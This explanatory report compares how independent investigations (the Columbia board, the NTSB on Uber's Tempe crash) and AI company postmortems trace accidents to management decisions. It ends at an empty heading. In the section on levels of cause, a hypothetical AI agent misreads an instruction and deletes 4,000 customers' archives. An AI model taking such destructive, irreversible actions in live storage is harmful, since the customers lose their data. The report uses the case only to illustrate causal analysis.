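# Organizational Causes in Independent Accident Investigations and in AI Company Postmortems

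## Organizational causes and who investigates them

An organizational cause of an accident is a decision, incentive, structure or habit of an organization or its regulator that made the accident more likely. The best-known finding of this kind concerns the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and breached the front edge of the left wing. The official inquiry, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), concluded in its *Report Volume I* that the management practices overseeing the shuttle program were "as much a cause of the accident as the foam".

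AI companies mostly investigate their own incidents. A typical published account explains a fault, such as a bug in an update, and how engineers fixed it. It seldom mentions the people who chose the release date or shortened the testing. Their decisions may not have mattered in those cases, or those who could have written about them may have had no reason to.

The omission matters because it affects what the organization fixes after an investigation. In *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), part of its report, the Columbia board complained that many investigators find the broken component, connect it to somebody's error, and stop there. The organization then repairs the component, retrains or replaces the person, and believes it has solved the problem.

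A more recent example is Starliner, Boeing's crew capsule, which had propulsion problems on both of its uncrewed test flights and again on its crewed one. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, NASA's chief, Jared Isaacman, said the earlier inquiries had stopped short of the direct cause, applied a fix, or accepted the problem as an unexplained anomaly. An independent investigation that NASA chartered in February 2025 named three root causes, the first of which was NASA's hands-off management of Boeing.

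### Three levels of cause

NASA's rules for investigating its own mishaps contain an unusually precise set of definitions. A proximate cause, for NASA (2017), is an event or condition immediately before the harm that directly produced it, and whose removal would have prevented it. A contributing factor may have helped to bring the harm about, but removing it would not have been enough to prevent the harm. An organizational factor is any operational or management structure that exerts control over the system at some stage of its life; NASA's examples include budgets, staffing, training, policy and management decisions. (These definitions come from version B of the rules. By February 2025, according to NASA's *Mishap Program Highlights 2024 Milestones and Improvements* (2025), the agency had reached version D and had nearly finished version E.)

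The levels can be far apart. In a hypothetical case, a company releases an AI agent that organizes files for small businesses, and the agent deletes the archives of 4,000 customers over its first weekend.

- The proximate cause: the release gave the agent permission to delete files in live storage, and the agent misread an instruction to clear out duplicates.
- A contributing factor: the alarm for bulk deletions went to a channel that nobody watched at weekends, so the deletions ran for nine hours. With someone watching, the company would still have lost some archives, though far fewer.
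- The organizational cause: the head of product had brought the launch forward by three weeks to get ahead of a competitor, which cut the review of the agent's permissions from ten days to one. An engineer asked for a delay. The request went to the head of product, who refused it, and nobody outside the product group had the power to hold a release.

All three descriptions are true, but if the company published only the first, readers would think the remedy was to change a permission setting.

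NASA reserves the term "root cause" for organizational factors, and tells investigators to continue their analysis until they have identified such factors or run out of data. By this definition, a wrong permission setting cannot be a root cause. Software engineers use the term more loosely, often to mean the bug.

NASA's definition is hard to apply to organizational causes, because it counts something as a root cause only if removing it *would have prevented* the accident, and investigators can rarely show that about a deadline or a budget. *Accident and Operational Safety Analysis Help*, an engineering-course text, notes that workers under time pressure do not always take shortcuts, although it is easy to assert that the pressure made them do so. In the invented case, a ten-day review might have missed the permission too. The definition at the head of this section therefore requires only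 that the accident would have been *less likely* without the cause. But every company has deadlines, and under this weaker standard an investigator could blame any accident on them. To justify blaming a deadline, the investigator has to trace how it led to the accident, by showing who felt the pressure and what they left out because of it.

### Latent conditions

The psychologist James Reason gave the usual account of how a management decision can cause an accident years later. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) separates active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the system, like the Chernobyl operators who switched off successive safety systems. Latent conditions come from the decisions of designers, builders, procedure writers and top management, and those decisions need not be mistakes. Latent conditions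 can provoke errors through time pressure, understaffing or inexperience, and they can leave long-lasting weaknesses in the defenses, such as alarms that nobody trusts. Reason pictures the defenses as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens only when the holes in many slices line up. Because a latent condition can lie dormant for years, somebody can find and correct it before anything goes wrong. In the invented case, the unwatched alarm and the missing power to hold a release are both latent conditions.

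*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) traces the Swiss cheese model's ten-year development and the objections to it. *Hot cheese*, which proposes a replacement, notes the complaint that the model is too simple and too static for complex systems. Another weakness, important for this report, is that an investigator can record "insufficient time for review" as a latent condition without finding out who decided how much time there would be.

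### The blameless postmortem

Software companies have their own tradition of writing up failures in postmortems. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's handbook on keeping large online services running, defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the actions taken to resolve it, its root causes, and the follow-up work meant to stop it from happening again. The usual triggers are technical, such as an outage beyond some threshold, a loss of data, or an engineer having to reverse a release. Senior engineers review the draft and ask, among other things, whether the root cause is deep enough, though Google does not specify how deep it should be.

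Google wants these documents to be blameless. The writer assumes that everybody involved had good intentions and "did the right thing with the information they had", and avoids accusing any person or team. This protects the flow of information, because people who expect punishment keep problems to themselves. Google gives the example of an engineer who told a company-wide meeting in 2014 how his release had taken down a critical service for four minutes, until he reversed it. Colleagues awarded him two bonuses, and the audience, including the founders, applauded.

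That seems clearly right for the engineer, but it works less well for more senior people. The head of product in the invented case also meant well and acted on the information available. A writer who takes this as given has little reason to ask why the launch date moved. And since the rule covers teams as well as individuals, even "the product group refused a request for delay" can look like an accusation. The safest option is a sentence that names no person or team, such as "the review did not catch the permission."

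Google's guidance does not require this outcome. It asks writers to look for the systematic reasons why a person or team had wrong or incomplete information, and that search could lead to management. But the writers and reviewers Google describes are engineers, and an engineer who writes that an executive's deadline caused an outage takes a risk that a rule against blame probably does not remove.

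Blaming individuals can hide the same decisions. Reason pointed out that it suits managers to separate a worker's unsafe act from any responsibility of the institution. A report can therefore omit the decision about the launch date whether it blames the engineer or nobody. Reason wanted a "just culture", in which people share an understanding of where the line falls between blameless and blameworthy acts. The Columbia board similarly held that looking at the context of decisions did not free individuals from accountability, and that resignations alone would not solve NASA's problems (Harwood, 2003, *CAIB issues bleak shuttle report*). A report can state that the head of product moved the date, and why, without calling it misconduct.

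Reporting forms for AI incidents do little to prompt companies to name management decisions as causes. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared several forms in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. On the European Commission's form, companies first describe what went wrong with the system and the likely cause, then give definitive root causes in a final report. The OECD asks whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, offers categories such as overreliance, misuse and human error, and leaves room to describe failures of the data, the model or the system. Companies could describe management decisions on either form, but none of these questions is specifically about them.

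### Four respects of independence

The Columbia report may differ from a company postmortem because outsiders wrote the report, while insiders write postmortems. But independence has several parts, and an investigation can have some without the others.

An investigator who is hired and paid by a company, and hopes for more work from it, has a reason to be lenient with the executives who hired them. The same problem arises inside organizations. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cited a 1990 government review which found that safety offices at NASA's field centers got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee.

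An investigation's scope matters separately from the investigator's independence. If a company asks only for the technical cause of a failure, even an outsider willing to criticize the company has no authority to discuss the launch date. The Columbia board widened its own inquiry to cover NASA's history, budgets and politics. Otherwise, its most important findings would have been outside its scope.

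Investigators also differ in what evidence they can obtain. Server logs can show what the agent deleted, but not who refused the delay. To establish that, investigators need the records that Sidhu and colleagues list as organizational context: oversight structures, documented safeguards, registers of assumed risks, and the paths by which people approve a decision or escalate a concern. A company that cooperates voluntarily can choose which of these to hand over. A body with a legal mandate (the authority that defines what it may investigate and compel) may be able to issue a subpoena, a legally enforceable order to produce documents or testimony.

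Publication comes last. Investigators may establish everything and still have no say over what the public reads if the company can edit, summarize or withhold the report.

The members of NASA's ordinary mishap boards are fairly independent of the program under investigation, but the boards are not independent of NASA. Most members must have no responsibility for the activity under investigation, and the chair must come from outside the program, because, as NASA notes, it is difficult to investigate one's own actions without bias. But every member is a federal employee, and NASA encourages but does not require its boards to include someone from another agency. A NASA official appoints the board, sets the scope in the appointment letter, and approves the final report.

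Completely separating investigators from the organization they investigate is probably neither achievable nor desirable, because the people who understand a complex system best tend to be the ones who built it. The Columbia board, for example, relied on some 400 NASA engineers.

### Safety investigations and legal proceedings

A safety investigation is meant to prevent a recurrence and is kept separate from proceedings that assign liability or punishment, which address narrower questions. In a prosecution, the state tries to prove that a person or company committed a crime. In a civil suit, someone who claims to have been harmed seeks compensation or a court order and must show that the defendant is legally responsible. In an enforcement case, a regulator decides whether a company broke a particular rule and may fine it or order changes.

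Any of these can uncover internal documents, sometimes more than a safety inquiry would get. But a court needs to explain an accident only as far as the legal claim requires, and a settlement can end a case before anyone explains the accident. In the invented case, bringing the launch forward by three weeks may well be lawful, in which case a prosecutor would have no interest in the decision that a safety investigator would most want to understand.

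The separation also affects what people are willing to tell investigators. An engineer who expects a lawsuit will talk to a lawyer before talking to investigators. NASA therefore leaves witness statements out of its mishap reports and files them as confidential and privileged. When a supervisor investigates a minor mishap, the safety office assigns someone to ensure the report is nonpunitive. The Columbia board took frank, off-the-record statements from many people in the shuttle program. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check findings against confidential testimony.

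### Five questions for a report

Whoever wrote it, a reader can test how far a report gets into the organization with five questions.

1. Does it name a management decision, and who had authority over it? A job title is enough. "Review time was insufficient" does not qualify, because somebody set the review time.
2. Does it explain the pressure behind that decision? This might be a competitor's launch, a budget cut, or a promise to a customer. Without it, the decision looks like one person's lapse, and the next person in the post will face the same pressure.
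3. Does it set out the earlier warnings, and what people did with them? The engineer's request for a delay is the obvious one in the invented case. Hindsight is a danger here: warnings look much clearer once everybody knows which of them came true, so a fair report also conveys how many others the managers were receiving at the time.
4. Does it identify a failure of oversight? Somebody other than the decision-maker, whether a safety team, a board of directors or a regulator, should have been able to catch the mistake. Either they did not know, or they knew and lacked the power to act, or they had the power and did not use it.
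5. Does it propose a remedy aimed at the organization? Changing the permission setting is a technical repair. Giving a person outside the product group the authority to stop a release is an organizational one.

Five negative answers do not prove that the writer hid something. Some incidents are small technical faults, and looking for managerial causes of a four-minute outage would probably waste time. A negative answer matters more when the harm was serious, similar failures had happened before, or other evidence, such as a court filing or a former employee's account, points to a decision the report leaves out.

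## The Columbia Accident Investigation Board

Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003. After 81.9 seconds, a piece of foam hit the left wing. It came from the left bipod ramp, a hand-sculpted wedge of insulation over one of the fittings that join the tank to the orbiter. Engineers spotted the strike on film the next day. The crew worked in orbit for another two weeks before the fatal re-entry, when hot gas entered the damaged wing.

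The wing failed because foam from the tank struck it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board began with two questions that this physical cause does not answer: why NASA had flown for years with a tank that shed foam, and why managers decided during the flight that the strike was harmless when some of their engineers were worried. Because both questions were about decisions, the Board examined e-mails, meeting transcripts, budgets and the agency's history.

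In chapter 7 of its report, the Board traced the organizational causes to the compromises that got the shuttle approved and to the years of tight budgets, shifting priorities and schedule pressure that followed. NASA had also treated an experimental vehicle as if it were in routine service. The Board found that people at NASA had come to rely on past success instead of testing, stifle dissent, and make decisions through an informal chain of command outside the agency's rules. The Board expected another accident unless NASA resolved these problems as well as the foam problem.

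### How foam loss became normal

The shuttle's designers required that the tank shed no debris that could endanger the crew, and they built the heat shield to withstand only trivial impacts. Parts of the shield are so soft that a thumbnail leaves a mark. Columbia's first flight, in 1981, violated the debris requirement, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had trouble clearing the shuttle for launch if they had known how much debris to expect.

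The Board found photographic evidence that the external tank had shed foam on 65 of the 79 missions for which it had images. The left bipod ramp, the source of some of the largest pieces, had lost foam on at least seven flights, about one in ten of those on which cameras could have shown it. NASA had missed two of the seven until the Board asked for a review of old film. After the first known loss from the ramp, in 1983, managers closed the case once technicians had repaired the orbiter, and the paperwork did not mention correcting the cause. By 1992 one office was calling foam loss an "accepted risk" and another held that it was not a safety issue, but in practice both treated it as a matter of replacing tiles between flights.

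In October 2002, a piece of ramp foam about 4 by 5 by 12 inches came off during a launch of Atlantis and gouged the insulation on a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which requires NASA to solve the problem or show that it is harmless before the next launch. NASA had classified every earlier ramp loss it knew about this way. This time, the program's managers assigned a lesser "action" at a meeting chaired by the shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore. The action was due on December 5, but the next shuttle was due to launch on November 10. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight, so NASA had agreed to fly twice before learning why the foam had come off.

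The case for flying rested on two slides. The manager of the tank project wrongly reported that the ramp's design had not changed. The manager also reported that foam loss had never caused dangerous damage, but that record did little to show that flying was safe. Linda Ham, a senior shuttle manager, attended that review. Less than three months later, while chairing the team that managed Columbia's flight, Ham reread the argument and e-mailed Dittemore that it "was lousy then and still is".

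The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already named this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the earlier shuttle accident. In her account, an organization comes to accept departures from its own standards because nothing bad has yet come of them.

The Board adopted the idea and described how it had worked at NASA. A part behaves in a way that violates the design requirements. Engineers study the damage, conclude that the vehicle can tolerate it, and let the next flight go ahead with a small fix or none. When the problem recurs, they compare it with the previous incident instead of the original specification, and because it looks familiar, they assume they understand it. A somewhat worse incident then widens the range of what looks familiar. NASA called an anomaly within past experience "in-family", and an event could be in-family and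 still violate a design requirement.

### The Challenger precedent

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, after hot gas escaped past an O-ring, a rubber seal in a booster joint. The presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, established that the joint had malfunctioned on earlier flights and that NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had come to accept the risk. The day before the launch, with unusually cold weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

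According to the Board, managers in both the Challenger and Columbia accidents asked engineers to prove that flying was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe. The engineers could not prove that it was unsafe, partly because NASA had spent little on testing a problem it regarded as minor.

The Board also noted that booster engineers had documented their growing concern before Challenger, whereas investigators found no comparable record for foam. Normalization may have gone further before Columbia, leaving fewer people who saw the foam as a deviation. The resemblance between the accidents is weaker support for Vaughan's theory than it looks, because Vaughan was one of the experts the Board consulted.

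### The Node 2 deadline

NASA planned to launch Node 2, the section that would complete the International Space Station's American core, on February 19, 2004. The date came from a 2001 planning exercise, when the station was over budget and NASA had to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep a schedule. By all accounts the date was realistic at first. Then a series of delays, including technical problems that grounded the shuttle fleet in 2002, used up the slack. By late summer of that year, NASA would need ten launches in less than 16 months to meet the date.

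The Board had plenty of evidence that managers cared about the Node 2 launch date. Headquarters sent them a screen saver that counted down to it. The shuttle and station managers briefed NASA's chief, Sean O'Keefe, every month, and typically used more than half their slides to show the days of margin left before the launch. Managers planned work over the holidays, arranged for a third shift, and skipped or deferred some tests. Senior managers told the Board there was no undue pressure, but the Board believed the workers who said there was.

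Connecting the date with the decision about foam was harder. The Board pointed to the mission after Atlantis's, which was to bring home a station crew. If NASA had held that launch beyond early December to investigate the foam, the crew would have exceeded its 180-day limit in orbit and Node 2 would have missed its date. Managers therefore had a motive for classifying the foam loss as an "action" rather than an anomaly. It is less clear whether they acted on that motive. The closest thing to testimony is a worker's remark that the pressure probably affected decisions subconsciously.

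The Board wrote in one passage that pressure from headquarters "unquestionably affected" Columbia, but its formal finding was only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" managers' decisions. The formal finding seems about right for the period before launch.

The evidence is stronger for the flight itself. Ham was also due to help manage the next launch, about a month after Columbia's return, and most of her questions about the foam concerned whether NASA could still justify that launch. Under NASA's rules, a serious unresolved problem would have delayed the launch, which could have pushed back Node 2.

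### Three requests for pictures

None of the launch cameras had a clear view of the impact, so engineers could not tell exactly where the foam had struck or how much damage it had done. The military could photograph the wing in orbit, and the engineers tried three times to get such pictures.

1. On January 17, the second day of the flight, Bob Page, who chaired the photo analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center.
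2. On January 21 a manager at United Space Alliance, the main shuttle contractor, asked Lambert Austin, a NASA manager at Johnson Space Center, what it would take to get pictures. Employees on the Debris Assessment Team, the group analyzing the strike, had raised the concern.
3. The same afternoon that team's NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, e-mailed managers in the engineering department to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

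By the morning of January 22, the Defense Department had started work in response to calls from Austin and Hale. Ham heard about this and asked several senior colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. None of them did. Ham never asked the Debris Assessment Team. According to the Board, NASA made and withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes.

The engineers took this as a refusal of their own request, which was only partly correct. They tried to work out what would count as a "mandatory" need for pictures, a phrase most of them could not define. In effect, they had to demonstrate the damage to get the images that would reveal it. Rocha wrote an e-mail that called the decision "bordering on irresponsible" and recalled the NASA posters urging staff to speak up about safety. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it because, he told the Board, he did not want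 to jump the chain of command.

Without pictures, the team relied on Crater, a formula for estimating how deeply debris penetrates tile. Engineers had calibrated it with projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, and this piece of foam was about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, but the team discounted the result, partly because the formula had overestimated damage in the small-scale tests. On January 24 the engineers presented their analysis to a manager and stressed the uncertainties. An hour later, the manager summarized the analysis orally at a meeting of Ham's team. The official minutes of the team's meeting do not mention the foam.

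Ham and others also believed that nothing could be done about a damaged wing. The Board asked NASA to study whether this was true. NASA's team concluded that technicians working around the clock could have had Atlantis ready to launch by February 10, five days before Columbia's crew would have run out of the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the cabin air. The crew could then have crossed to Atlantis by spacewalk. The rescue would have required everything to go right and managers to know about the damage before the seventh day of the flight.

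January 22 was the seventh day of the flight, so by NASA's timetable, pictures ordered that morning would probably have come too late. Page's request on day two could have saved the crew, but Hale did not call the Defense Department about it until day seven. That five-day delay may have mattered more than Ham's cancellation, though the cancellation is the most memorable decision.

### A safety office paid by the program

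Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam but were largely silent. One safety manager at headquarters called two colleagues about getting pictures from the military. The first said he had heard that the strike was "in-family". The second, Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official, said he would defer to the shuttle program.

The Board blamed NASA's organizational structure. Programs bought safety services from NASA's field centers, so the shuttle program decided how much safety checking to pay for. One official at Johnson Space Center held safety roles for the center, the program and headquarters, and was supposed to assess his own work independently. The shuttle program manager was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety but had only one person on staff for it.

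The office's analysis was also poor. Before the November 2002 launch, headquarters safety staff estimated a 99 percent chance that the ramp would keep its foam. The Board found that they had included the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to shed foam, and left out three known foam losses from the left ramp. The Board's own count for the left ramp implies a chance closer to 90 percent.

The Rogers Commission had tried to fix this in 1986 by recommending a headquarters safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. In 2003 the Board recommended an independent engineering authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could waive technical requirements. The Board's change was needed because 3,233 of the 4,222 hazards in the shuttle's most critical class had waivers.

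The Board took its models from the Navy's submarine and reactor programs and from the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks launches for the Air Force. It cited a failure rate of 2.9 percent for launches that involved Aerospace, against 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The difference is encouraging, though the two groups of launches presumably differed in other ways too.

### How the Board became independent

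The Columbia board began as NASA's own body, whereas President Reagan had created the Rogers Commission. O'Keefe activated the board on the day of the accident, under a contingency plan that NASA had adopted after Challenger, and named a retired admiral, Harold Gehman, as chair. NASA also wrote the board's charter.

This arrangement was awkward, especially because O'Keefe, who appointed the investigators, was closely tied to one of the pressures they would have to investigate. Employees associated the Node 2 date with him, and he had come to NASA to carry out a station plan he had proposed while at the White House budget office.

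Members of Congress objected that NASA was investigating itself. O'Keefe revised the charter to loosen the agency's control, and the Board gained members and staff from outside NASA. One new member, the former astronaut Sally Ride, had served on the Rogers Commission and pointed out the "echoes" of Challenger. Gehman also asked O'Keefe to take managers involved in Columbia's flight off the teams supporting the investigation. Otherwise, some of them would have been helping to gather evidence about their own decisions.

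The Board set its scope broadly enough to criticize people above NASA. It reported that the shuttle program had lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade, and told the White House and Congress to recognize the part their own decisions had played. An ordinary NASA mishap board would have found that difficult to write, because its report needs a NASA official's approval.

The Board also promised witnesses confidentiality. The benefit is clearest in its chapter on the schedule, where the workers who contradicted senior management are not named. The briefing slides and the screen saver support their accounts, so the finding does not depend on anonymous testimony alone.

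### The objection from hindsight

Warnings are easy to find once a shuttle has been lost. NASA was tracking thousands of hazards at the time and had flown 87 missions since Challenger without a major accident, under much the same kinds of pressure. Perhaps the foam stands out only because it eventually caused an accident.

The Board tried to reconstruct the foam decisions as engineers and managers had seen them, one launch at a time, and conceded that each decision had seemed correct on its own. The signals were mixed, because several clean launches would follow a bad one. NASA did stop launching, sometimes for months, when engineers found faults with an obvious link to disaster, such as bad wiring. The Board therefore rejected a comparison by the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, who had likened launching shuttles with known problems to Russian roulette. Unlike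 someone playing Russian roulette, NASA's managers did not think of the next launch as one that might be fatal.

This is a good answer, but it doesn't fit well with some of the Board's harsher judgments, such as the claim that managers showed little concern for mission safety. The case against the managers is strongest where it rests on what people knew at the time. While Columbia was still in orbit, Ham called the argument for flying lousy. Engineers sought pictures three times in the first week. NASA had handled a similar case differently in 1988, when debris hit Atlantis during launch and Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera the next day. In 1999, an outside review team had warned that the program was using past success to justify greater risk.

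Hindsight is a bigger problem for the more distant causes. The Board declared that "history is cause", but nobody can test whether managers would have ordered the pictures if the shuttle budget had been larger in the 1990s. The Board could show at most that years of cuts and deadlines made the accident more likely. That is enough for an organizational cause, but the link is much weaker than the one between the October 2002 decision and Columbia's launch with the same ramp.

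### Return to flight

The Board predicted that people inside NASA would resist the changes it recommended. It wanted NASA to complete 15 of the recommendations before the next launch, and NASA appointed a panel of outsiders, the Return to Flight Task Group, to check whether it had. In the summer of 2005 the panel judged that NASA had met 12 of the 15. The other three concerned hardware: stopping the tank from shedding debris, toughening the orbiter, and inspecting and repairing damage in orbit.

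The organizational reforms were not necessarily complete. Before the next flight, the Board had required only a detailed plan for the independent engineering authority and the new safety structure, so NASA could meet that requirement without having changed much. Seven members of the panel added their own statement criticizing NASA's leaders for often failing to set achievable expectations or hold people accountable for meeting them.

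Discovery launched on July 26, 2005. NASA had removed the kind of foam ramp that led to Columbia's loss, but a large piece broke off another section of the tank's foam that engineers had reviewed and left in place. It missed the orbiter. NASA suspended shuttle flights again until July 2006.

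## The NTSB investigation of the Uber self-driving crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving software was in control. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but was looking down until about a second before the impact.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on the crash 20 months later. The NTSB had its members, budget and legal powers long before Uber built a self-driving car. By contrast, the Columbia board gained much of its independence only after the shuttle accident, when NASA loosened the charter NASA had written for it.

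### How the NTSB works

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation and separated the two in 1974, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Congress also gave the NTSB the job of evaluating other government agencies involved in transport safety. The separation matters because the department includes regulators whose failures may have contributed to an accident.

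The President appoints the NTSB's five members with the Senate's consent, under the U.S. Code's *General organization* section. No more than three may come from the same party, and at least three must have relevant technical expertise. Members serve for five years, and the President may remove one for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, a safeguard that was later disputed. Congress funds the agency. A provision in the U.S. Code's *Other Government Agencies* (2011) requires the NTSB to send its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, and bars any other agency from insisting on reviewing it first.

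The U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies* section allows NTSB investigators to enter the site of an accident and inspect any related record, including electronic ones. The NTSB can also issue subpoenas for witnesses and evidence. If a company ignores a subpoena, the NTSB can go to a federal court, which can punish continued refusal as contempt.

The NTSB gets much of its evidence through the cooperation of companies and agencies that it makes "parties" to an investigation. The parties supply technical staff and data and can comment, but the NTSB's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the conclusions. In Tempe, the parties were Uber's self-driving unit, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation. The NTSB still named failings at both Uber and the Arizona department as contributing factors.

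The NTSB's investigation process favors companies over the people they may have harmed. In *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation*, published by the pilots' association AOPA, a lawyer notes that manufacturers get access to an investigation and a chance to comment, while pilots and their families rarely get either before it ends.

The NTSB puts its factual evidence in a public docket. The Tempe docket includes the NTSB's 16-page *Vehicle Automation Report*, other investigators' reports on Uber's operations and the camera footage, and material from Uber's reviews of itself. KPBS (2019) reported on the investigators' findings 12 days before the board members voted on November 19, 2019. Outsiders could therefore check the conclusions against the evidence.

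Federal law bars the use of any part of an NTSB report in a civil suit for damages over the matters it covers. The law makes no exception for factual findings, and Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report and Expert Opinion That Relied on It* describes a judge throwing out a report that one side had offered only for its facts. The rule presumably makes companies more willing to cooperate. It does not stop an injured person's lawyers from seeking the underlying documents from the company, and its wording does not cover criminal cases.

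The NTSB issues safety recommendations, which recipients are free to reject. It cannot regulate or punish anyone. It had issued 15,682 recommendations by September 2025. Its *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) counts 131 new ones that year, some prompted by a Boeing 737 that lost a door plug in flight.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It was traveling at about 45 mph, the speed limit, on its second lap of a test route. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened next from the car's data.

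| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
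| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software did not predict her movements correctly. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her past positions, so it kept treating a woman who was steadily crossing the road as a new object. It could use a pedestrian's past movement to predict her path only if it consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg. It also wasn't designed to assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

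At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required braking harder than Uber's limit of about 0.7 g. Because Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, they had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in such an emergency, while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. The car did not warn the operator when that second began.

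After that second, the car would only brake as hard as Uber allowed if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, even though hard braking might have made the impact less severe. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies said the two systems were incompatible, because their radars shared frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. With its braking switched on, the car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham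 Research, a British organization, found in a track test with a dummy that the same model either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

The operator's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down toward the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. She told investigators that just beforehand she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators recorded unusual events, but the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

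### The probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency. Automation complacency is people's tendency to pay less attention to an automated system when it rarely fails. The NTSB called the three failures "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

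### Safety risk assessment

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they had encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber had used motorized dummies on a closed course to train operators for this hazard, but the software's design did not account for it. Because the training took place before the crash, this criticism doesn't depend on hindsight.

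The NTSB accepted that software under development would have gaps, but it criticized Uber for also removing other protections. The company had disabled Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it, restricted its own car's braking, and stopped using a second operator. Each decision had a reason, but together they left one employee as the main defense against a fatal collision.

Nobody at Uber worked solely on assessing that combined risk. The self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also handled safety management but had no experience in it. This resembles the problem at NASA, where the person in charge of the shuttle program was also responsible for its safety.

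### Supervision of operators

Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, so Uber could have discovered that an operator was watching television. Managers said they checked the footage at random, but they could not document how often, and they admitted that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct. The Tempe center had 16 supervisors for 254 operators. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at footage of this operator before the crash, although she had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode.

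Uber made few checks on its operators, but the results should have worried it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber's rules classed using a phone while operating a car as a critical infraction, punishable by dismissal, but it fired only nine of the 18 and retrained the rest.

This is the best-supported of the organizational causes. The company knew about the problem and had a tool for detecting it, but rarely used the tool. Regular checks might not have caught this operator, but if she streamed a show on every shift, they would have made getting caught much more likely.

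### From two operators to one

Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road, and the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. Less than five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. According to Fortune (2019), other companies, such as General Motors' self-driving company Cruise, put two people in each car.

Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough for one person, and that using one operator per car let it put more test cars on the road. The NTSB concluded that this gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. A colleague in the passenger seat might have noticed Herzberg, and would have made it awkward for the operator to watch television. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that Uber had dropped the observer because everything was going so well,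 which he also called complacency.

The report gets closer here to a specific management decision than anywhere else, but it doesn't go as far as the Columbia board, which could quote e-mails and name the managers who wrote them. It doesn't identify who made the decision, even by job title, or explain why Uber wanted more cars on the road so soon or whether anyone objected.

The Information reported in December 2018 that a manager in Uber's testing operation had e-mailed executives days before the crash to warn them about unsafe cars and poorly trained operators. The NTSB's final report does not mention the e-mail. The NTSB had the power to demand documents and testimony, so a lack of legal authority doesn't explain the omission.

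### The missing safety plan

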